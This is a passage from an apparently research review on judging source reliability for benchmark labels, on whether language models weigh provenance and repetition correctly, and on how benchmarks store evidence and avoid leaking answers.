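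| Combined, starting from Freebase | 0.063 | 0.630 | 95.3% |
| Separated, starting from Freebase | 0.054 | 0.693 | 86.4% |
| Separated and pooled, starting from Freebase | 0.059 | 0.631 | 95.5% |

Separating the two kinds of error always reduced the squared error, but it made the ranking slightly worse when Freebase wasn't used. Only 11.5 percent of the test facts were true, so giving every fact a probability of 11.5 percent would have produced a squared error of about 0.102. Of the versions that didn't use Freebase, only the pooled one had a lower error than that.

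Starting from known answers helped more than separating the errors did. This gain may be inflated, because Freebase supplied both the starting information and the test answers. The test also counted true facts as false when Freebase had the wrong value, so the evaluation of these methods for finding unreliable sources relied on a single trusted source being right.

In a more direct check, Dong and colleagues manually examined 100 random websites that the model had rated above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Most of the others failed because their facts were trivial. PageRank, which measures popularity based on links, would have missed most of the trustworthy sites, since only 20 of the 85 scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model did not account for websites that copied from each other, and detecting copies among billions of pages remained an unsolved problem.

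Graders need to separate source errors from resolver errors in the same way, because the two have different remedies. If 5 of 100 labels are wrong, a grader can't tell from that number alone whether to replace the source or the resolver. Replacing a statistics office as the source because an AI agent can't read its PDFs would probably make the labels worse. To tell the errors apart, a grader needs several resolvers to read the same page and several pages about the same fact.

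The model also assumes that extractors make mistakes independently, but Kota's three AI readers did not make theirs independently. If all of a benchmark's resolvers misread a page in the same way, the model will attribute the error to the source. A person can read the stored copy to check whether the error was on the page.

### Do language models act on what they know about sources?

A record can improve an AI resolver's answers only if the resolver uses it. In several experiments, models identified the better source when asked but then gave it little weight.

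*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on pairs of conflicting reports, along with each source's track record. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both identified the more reliable source at least 99 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the track records, GPT-6 Sol's choices reversed completely, while Qwen's did not change. GPT-5.4's choices shifted by 6 percentage points after the swap, but by 70 when the researchers varied whether the reports were independent. A resolver may therefore use one field of a provenance record and ignore another.

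In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a similar gap in older models. All could rank sources by quality, but most repeated facts from fan fiction or anonymous rants nearly every time, even though the prompt told them to ignore untrustworthy sources. Models that reasoned before answering did better. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that two models moved toward a hint on multiple-choice questions even when the prompt said the hint's source was right 0 percent of the time, which should have moved them away from it. In forecasting, Wang and colleagues found that several models gave more weight to a launch date relayed on social media than to a newer official statement.

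Statistics can make a bad source more persuasive. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a work conversation in which four sources disagreed. One version included a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of 2,400 customers who stayed. The interval was 0.06 percentage points wide, but it should have been about 3.5 points wide. The models nearly always spotted this error when they reviewed the claim by itself. In the conversation, though, impossible statistics like this raised a source's influence about 74 percent as much as valid ones did.

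A checklist that named the exact errors to look for reduced trust in valid statistics as well as impossible ones, which Pradhan and Goley call blanket skepticism. But on a scale where 1 means following the source completely, GPT-5.4's reliance fell by only 0.04 for valid statistics, compared with 0.22 for impossible ones. A real resolver, however, would not know in advance which errors to check for.

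Models also tend to treat repetition as confirmation. In *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), 13 models generally preferred a government source to a social media user when the two conflicted. Showing the user's table twice moved the models' answers toward the user by an average of 30 percentage points, and all 13 then favored the user. Listing two users above a single copy of the table produced a shift of only 6 points. Telling the models to disregard repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Additional training removed nearly 80 percent of the effect in one small model.

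Subtler repetition can mislead newer models. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 medical papers that included two reports from the same clinical trial. In all 30 attempts, it correctly picked out the paper from a separate trial. But when it judged the combined evidence, it counted the second report as independent confirmation in all 15 attempts. These attempts covered only three medical topics, so they don't show how common the error is.

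### What happened when models saw the provenance

When Krishna and colleagues told GPT-5.5 that two reports came from one trial, it stopped counting them as independent in all five attempts, and it still gave credit to a separate trial. The much smaller Qwen3-4B received the same information but counted the two reports as independent every time.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on 80 false claims about invented people. The table shows the share each model accepted. The three copies had identical text but came from different outlets. The note identified them as reprints of one wire story, while the provenance table listed each report's original source without further instructions.

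| Model | One report | Three copies | Copies with a note | Copies with a provenance table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 42% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 1% |

Neither form of provenance significantly affected phi4. Three copies of a report are only as much evidence as one, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate should have returned to about 64 percent. Instead, the model rejected everything, including true claims about invented people. A resolver that did this would wrongly reject events that only one wire service had covered.

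Removing the copies from the model's input worked better for phi4. In a test that inserted claims into real news articles, this reduced its acceptance of false claims spread through AI rewrites from 67 to 14 percent, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points because repetition had made it more likely to accept those too.

The program that found the rewrites checked later articles for new names, dates and numbers. It wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports, but it caught only 11 of 63 pairs in which journalists had relied on the same source. Human writers often add details of their own, so recording a shared source when collecting the articles is safer than inferring it from the text.

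Two other results show how much depends on the model and the prompt. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports that a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19 when it was asked to assess documents' trustworthiness before rewriting its answers. Zhang and colleagues gave two larger Qwen models a structured record of the evidence. Adding a principle for weighing that evidence increased the influence of sources' track records by 39 and 47 percentage points. These conflicts had no correct answer, so the increase does not mean the models became more accurate.

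### No direct test for graders

There appears to be no published controlled test of whether provenance records make the grading of forecasters or agents more accurate. The closest evidence is the improvement in the flight data after researchers removed known copies, and the experiments with language models, which mostly used invented claims or a few selected cases. FABench keeps such records for its agent-written questions, but Wang and colleagues did not compare labels made with the records to labels made without them.

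*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) lists choosing between conflicting sources as an open problem and outlines an experiment to study it. Researchers would pair the same question with a true update, a plausible false one, or too little evidence to decide. They would vary the sources' dates and independence, then count how often the model changed its answer when it should and when it should not.

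To test whether provenance records improve grading, one group of resolvers could receive only the pages and another the pages with their records. People would then check both groups' labels against better evidence. If the records reduced wrong labels from 5 to 3 percent, each group would need about 1,500 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, though usually fewer if both groups graded the same questions.

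Using records to handle corrections makes sense even without such a test, because maintainers can look up the labels affected by a bad source only if someone recorded which source each label used. How much this would change real leaderboards is unknown.

### Storage, copyright and leaks

Storing the evidence for labels is cheap. At 2 megabytes a page, one copy for each of the 1,499 questions in Bosse and colleagues' set would take about 3 gigabytes. Saving every page hourly for 90 days to catch brief alterations would take about 6.5 terabytes, though keeping only the versions that changed would reduce this. Records of everything a forecasting agent reads also take up considerable space. Wang and colleagues have more than 100 gigabytes of them from testing models on 287 questions.

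Copyright can prevent the release of a benchmark's stored pages. Metales and colleagues instead published programs that rebuild their collection from a public news archive. Rebuilding works only while the archive keeps the articles, but a published hash lets anyone who obtains a copy check that it matches the original.

Some pages never reach an archive because the site blocks archiving software, requires a login or loads its data only after a visitor fills in a form. Others disappear later. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the pages needed to answer past questions had been deleted or put behind paywalls. Maintainers therefore need to save a page when they resolve the question.

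Old pages can also reveal answers when researchers test models on past events. A page of historical share prices may have an old date and a stable address but contain prices from last week. Chai and colleagues tested five models on 61 past questions with and without a filter that removed later information. The filter lowered their scores by 25 to 37 points out of 100. Some of this drop may come from lost evidence rather than blocked leaks, because the filter had access to the answers and could remove a legitimate early forecast that turned out to be right.

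FABench's filter reviews web pages without access to the question or the answer. It withheld 16 percent of the 302,561 pages it reviewed, including legitimate pages whose dates were unclear. When Wang and colleagues had it review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning, it found information from after the forecast date in 14 pages it had previously passed. Copies of web pages saved before the forecast date do not need this review, but they cover fewer websites.

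A provenance record contains the answer and the passage that supports it, so it is a leak if a forecasting agent can find it. Maintainers who plan to reuse their questions could at first publish only hashes of the stored pages and show the pages themselves to auditors. The hashes would commit the maintainers to particular copies without revealing what the pages say.
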